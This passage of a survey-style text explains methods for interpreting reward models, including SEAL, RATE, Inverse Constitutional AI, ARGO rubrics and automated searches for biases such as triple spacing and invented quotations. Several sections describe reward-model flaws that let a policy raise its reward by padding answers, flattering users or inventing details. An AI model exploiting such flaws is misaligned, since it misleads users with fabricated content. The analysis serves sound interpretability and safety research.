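A commenter on Riggs and Brinkmann's post asked whether autoencoders do better than the easier method that developers already use. Developers read high-scoring responses, notice, for example, that many are long or contain "thank you", and edit a response to see whether its score changes. Riggs answered that features can suggest hypotheses and help isolate an effect. For example, someone who shortens a response may accidentally remove the final full stop, and the features would show that the edit changed punctuation as well as length.

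The argument is plausible, but testing it requires comparing both methods directly, on the same reward model and with the same amount of effort. Shi and colleagues compared their features with random selection and reward margins, and Zhang and colleagues compared theirs with a random encoder and other reward models. Those comparisons show that the features contain useful information, but not that a researcher would find more faults with an autoencoder than by reading the responses.

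## Describing the reward model's preferences in words

A cluster of responses or an autoencoder feature is only a list of texts until someone describes what the texts share. Analysts usually have a language model write the description. They show it some texts from the group and some from outside it, ask what sets the members apart, and check the answer on texts it hasn't seen.

Clio names each cluster using texts from just outside it as well as texts in it, but Zhang and colleagues labelled each feature of their reward model by sending GPT-4o only the texts that activated it. The check on unseen texts can catch a label that fits other texts equally well, as long as some of the unseen texts are from outside the labelled group.

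### A small fidelity calculation

Suppose a group contains responses that give step-by-step repair instructions. The analyst sets aside 20 members and 80 non-members, then prompts a second language model to check whether each of three descriptions fits each text, without indicating which texts are members. For each description, precision is the share of matching texts that are members, and recall is the share of members that match.

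| Description | Members that fit (of 20) | Non-members that fit (of 80) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-organised answer | 20 | 60 | 25% | 100% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Answer with a list | 16 | 24 | 40% | 80% | 72% | 0.41 |
| Answer with numbered steps | 14 | 4 | 78% | 70% | 90% | 0.68 |

The third description is the best, although it misses six members. Accuracy is a poor measure here because calling every text a non-member would be right 80% of the time, more often than the description about lists. The correlation between fitting the description and belonging to the group penalises both missed members and non-members that fit the description. Movva and colleagues used a correlation for the same purpose, and their average of 0.33 would fall between the first two rows.

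The scores also depend on how many non-members are tested and which groups they come from. With 20 non-members instead of 80, and three quarters of them still fitting the first description, that description's correlation rises from 0.25 to 0.38. If the non-members all came from neighbouring groups full of lists, the second description would do much worse. Fidelity scores from different test sets therefore can't be compared directly.

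The second language model may cause some of the errors. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, tested language models on ten simple patterns that a short program can check exactly, such as whether a text has more than two commas. Qwen3-32B agreed with the program 93.9% of the time and Gemini Flash Lite 79.3%. On patterns that combined conditions or contained a "not", Flash Lite agreed only 58.2% of the time. A low score can therefore mean that the description is wrong or that the second model is bad at applying it.

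### Labels that mislead

A label can be too broad if it combines properties that have opposite effects on raters' choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tested the principle of choosing the response that "is more concise and structured" on 7,490 pairs from PRISM. A language model judged the principle relevant to 94.6% of the pairs, but it matched the rater's choice in only 42.7% of those. On the same data, a preference for numbered lists matched the rater's choice in 71.6% of the pairs where it was relevant, and a preference for overly long responses did so in 57.7%. The raters apparently liked some kinds of structure and disliked brevity, which the combined label doesn't show.

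Other labels describe the topic accurately but don't explain the preference. One of Zhang and colleagues' features covers analytical content about calculations, programming or mathematics. Two answers to a maths question both contain maths, so this label doesn't help to predict which will be preferred. It could still easily pass a fidelity check, because a judge can readily tell maths from other topics. A better check would be to show the judge two responses to the same prompt and ask which fits the description more closely. Zhang and colleagues also call the feature positive because its activation correlates with people's preferences, but an explanation of the reward model should use the sign of the feature's weight in the head instead.

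Several labels may also describe the same property. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied *UNMASK* to RewardBench 2, the ten main patterns for one subset included both responses of over 300 words and responses of over 350 words. For the safety subset, seven of the ten were versions of apologising or refusing. A reader who counts these as independent findings will overestimate how much the analysis found. Comparing the examples each label matches reveals most duplicates, even when the labels have little wording in common.

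### Relating named properties to the reward

Once the properties have names, an analyst can measure how strongly each one is associated with the reward. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this with the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF and a small open reward model from OpenAssistant. It used GPT-4 Turbo to label the texts for 19 properties. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, are target features, the values that the data should teach. The other 17 are spoiler features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might learn by accident.

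They then fitted the regression

r(x, y) = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … ,

where each f is 1 if the text has that property and 0 if it doesn't, and α takes a separate value for each pair. Each β is a feature imprint: the difference in reward that goes with the property when the other labelled properties stay the same. Because α absorbs anything the two responses share, the prompt offset does no harm.

Revel and colleagues compared the model with a predecessor that hadn't been trained on HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. This comparison is more convincing than either regression alone because both models scored the same texts with the same labels, so the change must come from the models. The change could still reflect something that often accompanies harmlessness in this dataset, such as a particular wording of polite refusals.

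The labels are a weak point. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) report in the preprint of *SEAL* that GPT-4 Turbo favored neither response in 73% of pairs, so the imprints of the two target features depend mostly on the remaining 27%. Some labels also changed when a different language model assigned them.

Their term "alignment resistance" means the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher. It was 26%. The abstract places this figure in the parts of the dataset where language-model labellers disagreed with the human raters, but the definition and the results make it a share of all pairs. The disagreement is a separate finding, which a breakdown by the predecessor's behaviour makes clear:

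| Reward model's agreement with raters | Share of pairs | Labeller's agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after training on HH-RLHF | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong before, right after | 26% | 74% |
| Right before, wrong after | 8% | 47% |
| Wrong before and after | 18% | 34% |

When the reward model still disagreed with the raters, GPT-4 Turbo usually agreed with the reward model. Revel and colleagues suggest that the two models share an understanding of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the raters'. The raters may also have made mistakes in those pairs. As Revel and colleagues warn, using one language model to judge another risks circularity, and agreement between the two doesn't show whether the models or the raters were right.

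"Resistance" is also a strong word for the model's error rate on its training data. Some of that error is unavoidable because raters are inconsistent. Without an estimate of how often they would contradict themselves, we can't tell how much of the 26% is a fault in the reward model.

A third measure, alignment robustness, describes how the reward model responds when the text changes. Revel and colleagues had a language model restyle 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. The reward model then agreed with the raters on 71% of them, down from 74%. Of the five properties they tracked, only sentiment had a significant effect. When the preferred response became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the rejected one rose by 13%, a small effect.

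### Patterns in RewardBench 2

Revel and colleagues chose their 19 properties in advance. *UNMASK* instead has GPT-4o read batches of examples without their labels and propose surface patterns. Each pattern comes with a line of code that tests for it, so no judge has to interpret the description. After repairing faulty code and merging duplicates, Ravuru and Srivastava keep a pattern only if it is significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

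They ran this on the six subsets of RewardBench 2 and found patterns in length and formatting. They say they didn't tell the method to look for these, but their prompt gives GPT-4o text length and punctuation density as examples of structural patterns. In the Focus subset, 82% of responses with more than 300 words were rejected ones. The odds ratio was 6.39, which implies that about 42% of the shorter responses were rejected ones. Having more than three bullet points was associated with rejection about as strongly. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed. Code of this kind can't express properties such as sarcasm or relevance, so that result doesn't rule out a pattern in meaning.

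Ravuru and Srivastava ran no reward model on this data, so they go too far in describing these findings as recovering known biases of reward models. In Focus, the long responses are the bad ones, so a model could score well by preferring short answers without judging their content, while a reward model with the familiar preference for length would do badly.

Some of the other patterns may not be shortcuts. In the safety subset, responses that refused a request involving personal information were always chosen, with an odds ratio of 161, but refusing is presumably the right answer to most such requests. In the Ties subset, responses that named a Harry Potter house were more likely to be chosen. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to annotation noise, but a simpler explanation is that some prompt asked for the name of a house.

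### Why association isn't enough

Ravuru and Srivastava's tests on text classifiers show that a model may not use a pattern even when it is strong in the data. They edited texts to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label, then measured the change in the classifier's prediction. For sentiment in film reviews, words like "terrible" and "superb" had average odds ratios of about 5, but removing them had no significant effect for any of the 13 patterns the researchers could test. The classifier evidently predicted the sentiment from the rest of the review. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, while RoBERTa, a similar network with better pretraining, relied on six, although both had trained on the same data.

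Scoring the responses with the reward model, as *SEAL* does, removes one of these gaps because the scores then come from the model itself. But when several properties occur together, the scores don't show which of them the model rewards. Suppose a reward model adds 2.0 for a worked example and nothing for a list. If 80% of responses with lists also have a worked example, compared with 20% of responses without lists, then responses with lists will score 2.0 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2 higher on average.

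A regression that includes both properties gives the correct estimates, 2.0 for worked examples and 0 for lists, but only if the labels are perfect. If the labeller gets "worked example" wrong in a random 10% of responses, the estimates become 1.33 for worked examples and 0.56 for lists. The estimate for lists rises because the presence of a list helps to predict which responses really have a worked example. More data doesn't fix this, and leaving worked examples out of the regression brings the estimate for lists back to 1.2. Error rates of 10% are common for language models that label texts.

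### Principles that survive a test

Findeis and colleagues evaluate descriptions by how well they predict choices. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge responses. Their method, Inverse Constitutional AI, starts from existing choices and searches for a constitution of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of those choices as possible.

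1. A language model sees one preference pair at a time, with the rater's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it.
2. K-means groups the embeddings of all the proposed principles, since many pairs produce nearly the same one.
3. The method keeps one random principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and votes for the first response, the second, or neither if the principle isn't relevant.
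5. The method drops principles that do more harm than good or are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

The clustering here groups statements instead of texts, as in RewardExplainer, which clusters explanations into general statements. The clustering seems to matter less than the testing. When Findeis and colleagues removed the clustering and other deduplication, results improved on two of four datasets and got worse on the other two. Removing the tests lowered agreement on all four. Plausible explanations of single choices are easy to produce, but many evidently don't hold for other pairs.

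The ranking in step 5 favours weak preferences that apply nearly everywhere. On PRISM, the principle of choosing overly long responses was relevant to 96.9% of pairs and right in 57.7% of them, a net gain of about 15 correct votes per 100 pairs. The principle about numbered lists was right far more often when it was relevant, but it was relevant to only 17.7% of pairs, so its net gain was about 8. A principle that was relevant to only 5% of pairs and always right on them would be discarded, however much it mattered for those prompts.

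A judge may also reproduce the choices without help from the constitution. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o agreed with the raters about as often without a constitution as with one. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the choices, so that the judge's default choices would usually be wrong. GPT-4o then agreed with 27% of the held-out choices on its own and with 66% when it used a constitution written from 65 reversed pairs. With 324 pairs, the figures were 34% and 61%. These results show that the constitutions contain information about the choices. But GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed data with the same constitutions, so how well a statement predicts choices depends on which model applies it.

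Findeis and colleagues also wrote constitutions for two individual users, who had made 9 and 12 choices, and tested the constitutions on those same choices. That is too little data to tell a user's taste from coincidence. They acknowledge that quite different constitutions can fit a dataset equally well, and that a principle's success doesn't show that any rater followed it.

### A rubric for the reward model

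Inverse Constitutional AI explains a dataset. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, apply a similar idea to reward models at OpenAI. Their method, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), looks for a rubric, a written set of grading criteria, that makes an LLM judge agree with the reward model. The objective is to choose the rubric that minimises the average of

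KL( P_RM(A preferred to B), P_judge(A preferred to B, given the rubric) )

over the preference pairs. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the judge's probabilities are from the reward model's. If the reward model gives A a 60% chance of winning, a judge that also gives 60% has a divergence of zero. A judge that gives 50% has one of 0.02, and a judge that gives 90% has one of 0.31, even though it picks the same winner. The objective therefore rewards a rubric for matching how strong each preference is, which counting winners would miss.

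ARGO trains a language model to write the rubrics by reinforcement learning, repeating four steps:

1. The writer produces a batch of candidate rubrics.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of pairs, and the rubric's score is its agreement with the reward model.
3. An update makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. A review of what worked and what didn't goes into the writer's next prompt.

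Sodhi and colleagues compared reward models trained on two populations of raters: population A, who resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and population B, experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. A top rubric for population A ranked relevance first, followed by concrete deliverables such as code and lists, which it rated highly even with minor inaccuracies. Accuracy ranked fourth. The rubric also favoured accepting the user's premise and using a confident, affirming tone. The rubric for population B favoured direct answers without a menu of options, penalised invented details and false claims to have used a tool, and favoured keeping refusals under 60 words.

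The rubric for population A describes a reward model that could teach a policy to flatter users and make things up, as Sodhi and colleagues conclude. The contrast between the populations is harder to interpret because the two groups saw different prompts and responses. As they note, the rubrics may differ because of this material as well as the raters' taste. Running both reward models on the same set of pairs would remove the difference in material.

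For population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' raw choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in those choices, giving the rubric a cleaner target. This is likely, but the post doesn't specify which labels were used to measure accuracy. If both figures measure agreement with the reward model, the first set of rubrics had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of labels used in the test. Even 76% accuracy leaves about a quarter of the pairs unexplained. As the AlpacaEval results show, this figure should also be compared with the accuracy of the same judge without a rubric.

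The form of a rubric depends partly on the judge that applies it. Early rubrics for population B contained elaborate rules, such as capping the overall score at 3 if a response invented a citation. Later ones dropped most of these rules and left the weighing to the judge, and agreement went up. The reward model hadn't changed, so dropping the citation rule doesn't show that it ignores invented citations. The judge may penalise them without the rule, or may have applied the rule badly.

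ARGO writes one rubric for a whole domain. A single rubric can hide opposite preferences on different kinds of prompt, just as an overall average can. Sodhi and colleagues consider one rubric too coarse for mixed data, such as sales reports together with legal documents, and propose combining shared criteria with a part that depends on the prompt. They don't know whether deleting an unwanted criterion and training a policy on the edited rubric would reliably remove the behaviour.

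A rubric can also predict the reward model's choices without naming the properties that cause them. Suppose a reward model prefers longer responses, and a rubric has a criterion for thorough, concrete help. Thorough answers are usually longer, so a judge using this rubric will agree with the reward model on most ordinary pairs, and ARGO will give the rubric a high score. A developer who relies on the rubric will expect training to make the policy more thorough, but the easiest way for the policy to raise its reward is to pad its answers. The two explanations predict different choices when a long answer contains little, or when a counterfactual pair differs only in length.

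## Testing an explanation by rewriting responses

A developer can test whether a reward model rewards padding or thoroughness by lengthening an answer without adding anything useful and scoring it again. Riggs and Brinkmann did this kind of test by hand. Researchers now have language models make the edits, so they can test one attribute on hundreds of responses.

A response and its edited version form a counterfactual pair if they differ, as nearly as possible, in one attribute only. The effect of attribute a on the reward is the average difference over n such pairs:

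E(a) = (1/n) Σ [r(x, y with a) − r(x, y without a)].

Both versions answer the same prompt, so the prompt offset cancels. Here is the calculation for five made-up pairs, where a is the use of numbered steps:

| Request | Reward with steps | Reward without steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unblock a sink | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Change a tyre | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Write a condolence card | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
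| Reset a router | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Boil an egg | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Average | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The estimated effect is 0.7, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.5, so five pairs are too few to tell whether the effect is positive or negative. With 200 pairs and the same spread, the margin of error would be about 0.09.

Editing avoids the earlier problem of crediting lists for the worked examples that often accompany them. The editor can add a list to a response without adding a worked example, as long as it makes only the requested change.

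### What else the rewriter changes

Language models rarely change only the requested attribute when they rewrite a response. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whichever attribute it has been told to change. If the reward model gives higher scores to correct spelling, the attribute's measured effect will include the effect of those corrections. The rewriter's general style may also affect the score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found, among others, a bias towards the styles of particular language models.

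Reber and colleagues tested for such side effects by having a language model reverse the sentiment of responses from HH-RLHF and then reverse it back. The rewards from ArmoRM did not return to their original distribution, so the rewriting must have changed something besides sentiment.

Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), uses the second rewrite to correct the estimate. Suppose that positive sentiment adds 1.0 to the reward and correcting typos adds 0.5, and that the rewriter always corrects typos:

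| Text | Positive sentiment | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | Yes | 2.0 |
| Rewrite | Yes | No | 3.5 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | No | No | 2.5 |

Comparing the rewrite with the original gives an effect of 1.5, which includes the effect of the typos. RATE compares the rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite and gets the correct 1.0, because neither text has typos. RATE uses the original only to produce the first rewrite, so the original's reward doesn't enter the estimate.

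For a response y that lacks the attribute, the difference is

r(x, add(y)) − r(x, remove(add(y))),

and for a response that already has it, the difference is

r(x, add(remove(y))) − r(x, remove(y)).

RATE averages these differences separately for the two kinds of response, then combines the two averages, weighted by how common each kind is. The two averages can differ a lot. For example, responses that already contain a safety warning may mostly be about medicines or power tools, where removing the warning greatly lowers the reward, while adding a warning to a poem may not raise the reward at all. A developer who wants to know whether a policy will learn to add warnings during training needs the average for responses that lack them.

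Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two main conditions. The rewriter's side effects mustn't depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute. The side effects' contribution to the reward must also add to the contribution of everything else, including the attribute, with no interaction between them. They use the theorem to show that the method can work, and don't claim that real rewriters always meet the conditions.

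A language model usually lengthens an answer when asked to make it more helpful and shortens it when asked to make it less helpful. The two texts that RATE compares then differ in length as well as helpfulness, and more rewrites won't remove the difference. Whether that is an error depends on what the researcher means by "helpful". Reber and colleagues point out that "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" are different instructions, so they test different attributes.

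RATE also fails if the side effects build up with each rewrite, because it compares a text rewritten once with one rewritten twice. If each rewrite adds 0.2 to the reward by making the prose smoother, RATE's estimate is 0.2 too low for responses that originally lacked the attribute and 0.2 too high for those that had it.

Sometimes a rewrite can't change one attribute without changing another. In one film review that Reber and colleagues print, the reviewer claims to be kind for giving the film a 2 instead of a 1, then calls it the worst movie. GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but left the rating alone, so the rewritten review contradicts itself. A reward model that penalizes contradictions will give it a lower score. The second rewrite restores "worst", which removes the contradiction along with the positive sentiment. Changing the rating too would have avoided the contradiction, but it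 would also have changed a fact.

Reber and colleagues report that RATE recovered the correct effects in their experiments, while simple averages over labelled responses and single rewrites picked up accidental associations in the data. RATE needs twice as many rewrites, so researchers who want to test hundreds of attributes often use only one per response.

### Edits that change the winner

A researcher can ask which edits would have changed the outcome of one comparison, instead of averaging rewards. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) bases its edits on a fixed list of 15 attributes: avoiding the question, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity and verbosity.

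For each attribute, a language model picks out the words in the two responses that relate to it. It then edits around those words, making the higher-scoring response worse or the lower-scoring one better. This produces 15 edited versions of each response. The reward model compares each edited version with the original of the other response. Jiang and colleagues call an edit a counterfactual if it changes which response scores higher and a semifactual if it doesn't.

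Their example is a question about how to pass a chemistry exam. The winning response advises the student to revise bonding types and practise with a friend, and the losing one vaguely suggests reading a book. Replacing "bonding types" with "some things" makes the winner less helpful and lowers its reward, but it still wins. Replacing "practise with a friend" with "copy from a friend" makes it lose. In this comparison, some vagueness would not change which response the reward model prefers, but advice to cheat would.

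Jiang and colleagues describe the model as a whole by repeating this for many comparisons and counting how often editing each attribute changes the winner. If edits to harmlessness nearly always change it and edits to clarity rarely do, the model is much more sensitive to harmful content than to muddled writing. They then search for individual comparisons whose reward changes best match this overall pattern, to give readers typical examples as well as the frequencies. They tried the method on three open reward models, none with more than 1.4 billion parameters.

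Counting changed winners makes it easier to compare reward models that use different scales. The thresholds chosen by Viswanathan and colleagues show that a difference of 1.0 is small for the Skywork models and very large for ArmoRM, but a changed winner means the same thing for both. However, the count also depends on how close the original comparisons were. An edit that lowers the winning response's reward by 1.0 changes the winner if the margin was 0.5 but not if it was 3.0. A model could therefore appear sensitive to every attribute because the sample contained many close pairs. Comparing attributes on the same pairs is safer than comparing frequencies from different datasets.

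The size of the edits also matters. Advice to cheat is a bigger departure from good advice than a slightly vague phrase, so the chemistry example doesn't show that the model generally gives harmlessness more weight than helpfulness. Several of the 15 attributes also overlap. The vague version is less informative, less clear and less helpful, so one change could be credited to three attributes.

### A search for unwanted preferences

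A fixed list also limits what anyone can find, and few people would think of putting three spaces between words. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, whose 20 handwritten topics supplied the prompts, built a search that writes its own list. It looks for attributes that raise the reward from Skywork-V2-8B but make a response worse according to an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each topic, the search works as follows:

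1. Six language models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores their responses.
2. Another language model reads several responses to the same prompt, sorted by reward, and proposes attributes that might explain the order. The researchers reverse the scores it sees and ask what the low-scoring responses have in common, which encourages it to look for faults.
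3. The search groups about 256 proposals by meaning and keeps 64 distinct ones.
4. A rewriter adds each attribute to a sample of responses. The reward model scores the originals and the rewrites, and the judge picks the better version of each.
5. The search drops attributes that the reward model dislikes or the judge likes. From the rest, it favours those that no other attribute beats on both counts, by raising the reward more and losing more often with the judge.
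6. A language model writes four variations of each surviving attribute, and the search returns to step 4.

With the main settings, this tests 64 attributes in the first round and 64 new variations in each of four further rounds, or 320 in all. The variations appear to help, since with the same total of 320, five rounds gave better results than three, and three gave better results than testing all 320 at once. But Wang and colleagues ran each setting only once, and only six topics produced anything to compare. They ask for more runs before anyone draws firm conclusions. Their ICML 2026 abstract omits this caution and repeats the preprint's claim that iteration "outperforms" a flat search.

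Searching through hundreds of attributes will turn up some that look good by chance, so the last step is a stricter test. Three rewriters (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) each add the attribute to responses in a separate test set. For both the reward model and the judge, Wang and colleagues take the second-smallest of the three p-values, double it, and multiply by 17 because there were 17 candidates. An attribute passes if both results are below 0.01, which requires uncorrected p-values below about 0.0003 from at least two rewriters.

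The 17 candidates came from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 passed for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows six candidates, with one figure per rewriter. The judge's win rate is how often it preferred the version with the attribute.

| Added attribute | Topic | Change in reward | Judge's win rate | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three spaces between words | Political opinions | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | Yes |
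| Unsourced quotation from an official | Made-up events | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 | Yes |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 | Yes |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical behaviour | 1.87, 1.57, 0.12 | 0.23, 0.57, 0.21 | Yes |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | No |
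| Long bullet points or paragraphs | TikTok ideas | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | No |

The last row shows why one rewriter isn't enough. With only the rewriter that produced 6.37, long bullet points would have appeared to be the strongest bias in the list. The other two rewriters produced almost no effect, so most of the 6.37 probably came from something else that this rewriter added.

Requiring two rewriters out of three still lets some doubtful cases through, because the rule applies to the reward model and the judge separately. For the attribute about getting caught, only one rewriter's edits both raised the reward and lost with the judge. Another's raised the reward, but the judge slightly preferred them. The third's lost with the judge but hardly changed the reward. The same thing happened with the attribute about encouraging conspiracy theorists to document their observations.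 The evidence for these two attributes is clearly weaker than for the other eight.

"Hope this helps!" failed the test for a different reason. It raised the reward by about 0.9 with all three rewriters, but the judge rated it as neither better nor worse, and the test requires a rating of worse. A developer would probably still want to know about it, because a policy in training could gain that 0.9 on every Python question by adding three empty words. The judge may also rate something as worse when it is good. For example, some readers may think it kind to mention professional help to a user distressed by a conspiracy theory, in which case the reward model's score is right and Claude's judgment is wrong.

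The search compares each rewrite with the original response, so some of the measured effect may come from the rewriting itself, which is the problem RATE was designed to fix. Using three rewriters removes the quirks of any single one but not those they share, and all three may well write better prose than the smaller models that produced many of the originals. Wang and colleagues told the rewriters to leave mistakes alone, and when another language model rated the pairs on avoiding unnecessary changes, most got 9 or 10 out of 10. They acknowledge that this can't guarantee that the attribute's effect is separated from that of other changes. Having each rewriter remove the attribute again, as in RATE, would measure how much of the effect comes from rewriting alone.

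To save money, they also used the original responses as the versions without the attribute, even though some already had it. Praising the user's vigilance was one of the ten attributes that passed, but 33% of the originals in the conspiracy topic already did this. Adding praise to those responses changes little, so the measured effect is probably too small.

### Three spaces between words

These problems affect the spacing result least. A one-line program could make the edit perfectly, and the three rewriters gave similar results. None of the sampled responses had three spaces between words, so the search must have reached this attribute by varying an earlier proposal.

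Wang and colleagues then measured the effect of triple spacing on all 20 topics. Here are nine of them:

| Topic | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | +2.37 |
| The model's consciousness | +2.31 |
| Political opinions | +1.39 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 |
| Mathematics problems | −1.42 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Scientific explanations | −2.34 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

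The effect of spacing on the reward is positive on 13 topics and negative on 7, and the average over all 20 is only 0.07. This is the clearest real example of opposite effects cancelling across groups of prompts. Someone who tested only a general mixture of prompts could easily have concluded, wrongly, that spacing doesn't affect the reward.

Nobody has explained why wide spacing raises the reward on some topics where a model might refuse or avoid giving an opinion, and lowers it on many where the user wants a usable product such as an email or code. Perhaps wide spacing makes evasive responses harder for the network to detect. One could check this by splitting the responses on each topic into refusals and answers and measuring the effect on each group. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers who study the network's internals could investigate the spacing bias.

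### Invented details

The bias towards invented content is more worrying because a policy is much more likely to produce such content. In one prompt, a user asked whether a newspaper had published a correction to a poll only on its website. A model had replied that it couldn't provide information about specific articles. The rewriter kept this sentence and added a quotation from an invented editor-in-chief, Jane Doe. Additions like this raised the reward by more than 1.0 on average with each of the three rewriters.

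In a follow-up study of hallucinated detail, Wang and colleagues told the rewriters to keep refusals as refusals and answers as answers, so that the reward wouldn't rise just because a response had become more cooperative. Adding invented detail still raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the version with that detail in only 15.6% of pairs. The reward model apparently rewards specific detail without detecting whether it is true. Training on such rewards gives a policy an incentive to invent details whenever it lacks the answer.

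These results cover only one family of reward models, Skywork-V2, because the judge was too expensive to run on more. Thirteen of the 20 topics produced no candidates. The models may still have biases on those topics, but a test with injected biases suggests that the search seldom misses strong and common ones.

### Training a model to write explanations

The search tests hundreds of attributes for each topic, but its results describe the topic as a whole and don't explain why one response beat another. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) trains a small language model to write explanations of individual comparisons directly, using the results of rewriting tests as the training signal.

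The explainer receives a prompt and two responses and is told which one the reward model scored higher. It writes several short statements, called mechanisms, each of which names something that the winner does and the loser doesn't, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it". A rewriter then tests each mechanism in both directions:

- The add test puts the behaviour into the losing response, and its reward should rise.
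- The remove test takes the behaviour out of the winning response, and its reward should fall.

Before any rewriting, a language model checks that the behaviour distinguishes the responses and quotes the words that show it. The rewriter is told to stay close to those words.

Training has two stages. The explainer first learns to imitate mechanisms written by GPT-4o. It then writes several sets of mechanisms for each training pair, and the rewriter tests them all. Mechanisms that pass both tests become chosen outputs, and an equal number that fail at least one become rejected outputs. He et al. train the explainer on these with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a language model more likely to write the chosen outputs and less likely to write the rejected ones. The finished explainer can explain a new pair without any rewriting.

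They tested it on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three mechanisms per pair. FsfairX, Skywork-V2-1.7B and RM-Mistral-7B are all open models. The table shows the percentage of mechanisms that passed both tests, using a 4-billion-parameter explainer:

| Source of the mechanisms | FsfairX | Skywork-V2-1.7B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 21.1 | 23.1 | 19.2 |
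| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 35.0 | 38.1 |
| Explainer before DPO | 32.3 | 27.1 | 38.0 |
| Explainer after DPO | 48.4 | 41.4 | 42.9 |

Training on test outcomes took the explainer from slightly worse than its teacher, GPT-4o, to considerably better. The evaluation used a different rewriter from the one that supplied the training signal, so the improvement isn't specific to that rewriter, although both were small OpenAI models.

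Yet more than half of the mechanisms still fail. The highest pass rate for any combination of explainer and reward model is 48.4%, on FsfairX. If every edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, 25% of mechanisms would pass both tests by chance. The trained explainer was supposed to save users the work of rewriting responses, but any single explanation it gives is still a guess that they need to test that way before acting on it.

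The failures are hard to notice by reading. When a judge saw a mechanism and both FsfairX responses without knowing the scores, it matched the mechanism to the higher-scoring response 91.6% of the time. So at least 43% of the mechanisms correctly describe how the winner differs from the loser but don't move the reward as predicted in both directions. In the terms for clusters and features, these descriptions have good fidelity and poor faithfulness. Some failures may come from bad edits, and some behaviours may matter in only one direction. If a response already has three examples, removing one might not change the reward.

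The 21.1% for the fixed list isn't a fair measure of Jiang and colleagues' method, from which He and colleagues took the attributes. Jiang and colleagues edit responses along all 15 attributes and then report which edits changed the winner, whereas GPT-4o had to guess three attributes for each pair before any testing. The 21.1% does show that broad names such as "clarity" make poor guesses.

### What a passed test can hide

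The printed examples show that even a mechanism that passes both tests may explain little of the difference in reward. For the prompt "Why are waves always on land?", the winning response scored 4.6 and the losing one −4.2, a margin of 8.8. The mechanism was that the winner invites the user to specify the type of wave, but removing this invitation lowered the winner's reward by only 0.3.

The add test produced a larger gain of 2.5, but the rewriter didn't only add the invitation. It also removed an irrelevant question at the end of the losing response about whether there are water waves on the moon. Deleting that question might have raised the reward by itself. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini had given these rewrites average scores above 9 out of 10 for making only the necessary changes.

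Another example shows a real fault in RM-Mistral-7B, which rewarded a response for looking like a worked solution. The prompt asked for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. The model gave a reward of 4.8 to a response that worked step by step to v = 24 and 2.4 to one that just stated v = 4, though both answers are wrong. Rewriting the responses supported this explanation. Adding steps to the short response raised its reward by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its reward by 3.6.

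The loss of 3.6 is larger than the whole margin of 2.4. Unlike the shares from a linear head, the effects of edits don't have to add up to the margin, because one edit often changes something that another mechanism also describes. If three mechanisms have effects of 3.6, 1.0 and 0.5, those numbers aren't percentages of an explanation.

### From single pairs to general statements

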